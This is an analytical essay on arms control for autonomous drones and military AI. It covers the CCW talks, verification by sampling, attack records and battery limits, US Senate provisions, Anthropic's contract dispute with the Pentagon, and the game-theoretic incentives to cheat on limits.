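*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night of the talks. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and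 restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on informal conversations, but Rauf describes the same changes. Løvold's account of the bargaining does not mention China.

The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Dropping the verb "negotiate" probably mattered less than the campaigners' reaction suggests, because Russia could have vetoed the finished protocol even if it had agreed to that wording. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said a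 protocol "remains a possibility".

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW had failed to ban either. Rauf thinks they might do so again if there is no agreement in the next two years. But the United States, China and Russia joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty could stop many countries from buying autonomous drones without affecting the three largest programmes.

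### Voluntary rules and direct talks

The United States says it prefers voluntary rules to a treaty. Early in 2026, at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a set of voluntary rules, according to Hiebert. The United States, China and Russia did not. The United States had signed the previous summit's document in 2024, and China had endorsed the one before that, in 2023. Because the 2026 rules were voluntary, opposition to binding limits can't be the only American objection. Either the Trump administration disliked the content, or it no longer wants any international statement on the subject.

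The United States and China could instead make their own deal. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries have announced no similar understanding about drones. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for practical dialogue on AI in warfare.

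Even the nuclear principle did not lead to agreement at the United Nations. In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. They may have objected to other parts of the text, but the vote suggests that governments can share a principle and still fail to agree on wording.

### What inspectors could see

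Even three willing governments would have trouble checking whether the others complied. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could limit long-range missiles because silos and submarines were few, large and visible to satellites. An inspector would learn much less from a small drone. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole attack by itself, yet its crews reportedly approve every target. Tan writes that what makes a weapon autonomous is partly "the choice to let it do so". An inspector who took an Altius apart would find the same camera, computer and warhead whether or not its crew approved the targets.

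Some older weapons were easier to classify. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars on its own. Inspectors could recognize its purpose from its design, so they could enforce a limit by counting Harpies. To classify newer drones, they would have to read the software.

If a treaty allowed inspectors to do that, they could examine a random sample. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, they would need to check roughly:

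drones to check = 3 × drones in the fleet / drones with forbidden software

Large fleets make it easier to hide a given number of autonomous drones. If a state secretly put autonomous targeting on 1,000 drones, enough for a serious surprise attack, inspectors would need to check about 30 drones in a fleet of 10,000 to be likely to find one, but about 3,000 in a fleet of a million. Each check would take an expert some time. Inspectors could still catch a state that converted a large share of its drones.

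The formula assumes that inspectors can choose from the whole fleet, including drones in unmarked crates, and that nobody changes the software after they leave. The second assumption is weaker, because an army that can update a drone against new jamming within days can also install a different targeting program. A rival that read the code would also learn how the drone navigates and what confuses its camera, which would help the rival defeat it, so a state would have good military reasons to refuse inspection of the code even if it was keeping its promises.

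Hardware can still provide clues. A drone with no antenna cannot have a supervisor after launch. A treaty could require every drone with target-recognition software to carry a working radio, and inspectors could check for the radio without reading any code. But the presence of a radio would not prove that anyone was using it, and jamming could cut the link.

### Testing the proposed limits

Records of attack decisions might avoid some of these difficulties. The crew's equipment could store the approved target types, the search area, the time limit and the name of the person who authorised the launch. It would have to record most of this before launch, because a one-way drone destroys its own memory on impact and may be unable to transmit.

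A rival would suspect that someone had edited the records. To address this, a state could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the attack, which is a short code calculated from the record that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The state could keep the record secret and reveal it later if a dispute arose. If American drones sank a ferry by mistake, Washington could show Beijing that the drones had been ordered to attack only landing ships. The fingerprint could not show that the original entry was true or that there had been no unrecorded launches, so records are more useful for explaining accidents than for detecting violations.

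A ban on autonomous attacks against people has a better chance. The ICRC has proposed one since 2021, along with limits on where, when and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. The American exemption for automatic defences already distinguishes between objects and people. A recovered drone can also provide evidence, because recognition software often contains a list of the objects it looks for. Investigators said they found such a list in the unencrypted memory of the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

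Encryption would make that harder next time, and a programmer can put "person" back on a list in minutes. The ban also would not protect everyone, because a drone that attacks trucks kills their drivers. But armies could still attack soldiers with drones that people control, so they would give up less than under a general ban on autonomous attack.

Limits on area and duration are hard to verify when they exist only as software settings. A battery provides a physical limit. A basic FPV drone that flies 19 km at 60 km/h has to come down after about 19 minutes, whatever its software allows. A treaty could therefore permit autonomous search only on short-range drones, and inspectors could check the batteries. This rule would exclude Shahed-type drones and most of the drones that the United States or China would need over the Taiwan Strait, so both governments would probably reject it. It would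 not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone crashed close to the petrol station it was sent to attack. A ban on autonomous attacks in populated areas would have covered that case.

Caps on numbers work badly for drones that last only weeks. An army allowed to hold 100,000 drones could use up and replace its whole stock twice a month at Ukraine's rate of use. Inspectors would also have to monitor factories, including civilian ones that can switch to military production.

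Caps could also encourage automation. With 10,000 drones and a 15 percent hit rate, an army can expect 1,500 hits. If guidance software raised the rate to 75 percent, as the interviews in Ukraine suggest it can, the army could expect 7,500. An army that cannot buy more drones has a stronger reason to buy better software for the ones it has. Caps make more sense for collaborative combat aircraft, which number in the hundreds at most and need airfields that can be monitored by satellite.

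### The Senate's provisions

A government can also restrain itself without knowing what its rivals are doing. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. According to Arms Control Today, the bill would require these weapons to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

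On a strict reading, these provisions require more than the directive, which lets a crew launch a drone and take no further part. Nobody is supervising a drone that has lost its link. The Pentagon could argue that a timer ending the search is a method of termination, and the courts or Congress would have to decide whether that was enough.

The provisions have support from both parties, since they largely follow a Democratic bill and the Republican majority accepted them into the draft. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It would give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without the staff to run the tests. The draft would firmly prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing targets for one.

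### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract through its safeguards on Claude. The company said it would keep its safeguard on fully autonomous weapons at least until its models could reliably avoid hitting civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. Hiebert notes that hours later, American forces reportedly used Claude in their operations in Iran because it was built into the Maven targeting system.

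In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

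If the ruling stands, a company may lose military customers for building its own limits into a model. Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably answer that elected governments should decide how weapons are used, and that soldiers cannot depend on software a supplier might switch off. That is a strong argument against leaving the limits to companies, but it holds only if Congress or the Pentagon sets limits of its own.

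Other companies quickly reduced the effect of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the designation, and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to supply a model. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud and so could not be built into weapons. This would keep them off drones that have to choose targets without a radio link, but the restriction does not cover orchestration software, so a model at headquarters could still choose targets and send instructions to drones.

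Small drones do not need these models, because they can run open-source recognition software on cheap computers to tell trucks from trees. An AI company can refuse to help plan a bombing campaign, but it has little power over that software.

### Restraint in China and Russia

China told the CCW's 2021 review conference that weapon systems should remain under human control, but it has published no rules for applying this principle. The Communist Party's wish to control its officers may even lead it to favor automation. Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military purchasing requests suggest that leaders want AI partly to make up for their distrust of senior officers, more than half of whom Xi has purged since 2022, according to Hiebert.

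Russia's clearest restraint is practical, in that its commanders still use pilots where pilots work better. Nothing public suggests that a law would stop them from changing this. No company in China or Russia seems to have challenged the military openly as Anthropic did, and one that tried could not count on an independent court. Outsiders can therefore see an American limit much more easily than a Chinese or Russian one, which makes it hard for American officials to trust that restraint is mutual, even if it is.

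### Who loses by holding back

Opponents of limits argue that a state that keeps them may lose battles to one that does not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states accepted this argument about mines when, after watching the war in Ukraine, they decided to leave the 1997 ban, which Russia never joined. In a war over Taiwan, American or Chinese commanders might miss ships and missile launchers moving inside a jammed area if they had no drones that could find their own targets.

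Rivals can end up worse off even if each acts sensibly. Suppose a state that automates alone gains 10 points a year and its rival loses 10. If both automate, these advantages cancel. Any state that automates also loses 4 points a year to accidents. If neither automates, each scores 0, and if both do, each scores −4. But a state that automates alone scores 6 and leaves its rival with −10, so each does better by automating, whether or not the other does.

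An agreement can change this if cheating comes to light soon enough. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating after some years and automates too. Over ten years, the cheat gains only if:

6 × years undetected > 4 × (10 − years undetected)

Cheating therefore benefits a country only if it stays hidden for more than four years. In a war that both sides expect to last one year, it needs to stay hidden for only about five months. This is one reason to agree on limits in peacetime, and it helps explain why Russia, already at war, would see little benefit in them.

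The result also depends on the size of the advantage. If automating alone were worth 3 points instead of 10, the harm from accidents would outweigh the advantage, and neither state would want to automate, even without a treaty. The real size of the advantage is uncertain because terminal guidance already provides much of the benefit and no army has yet used autonomous targeting on a large scale against moving targets in jammed areas.

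The three states also have reasons to want limits on everyone else. They own the aircraft carriers, air bases and refineries that cheap drones threaten. Deen reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. A ban could discourage states and companies from selling finished weapons to armed groups, though it would not stop those groups from downloading recognition software.

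Not all limits need inspectors. The CCW's 1995 ban on lasers that permanently blind soldiers has no inspection system, and the United States, China and Russia have all accepted it. These lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, so their ban is weak evidence that a ban on a more useful weapon would hold.

A closer model is the agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent incidents at sea. It set rules for how ships and aircraft behaved near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks, but did not limit how many either side owned. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. The United States and China could promise to keep armed drones a fixed distance from each other's crewed ships in peacetime and to warn each other when they lose contact with a drone. Each navy could check the distance rule with its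 own radar. The warning rule would be harder to enforce because only the drone's owner would know that the link had failed.
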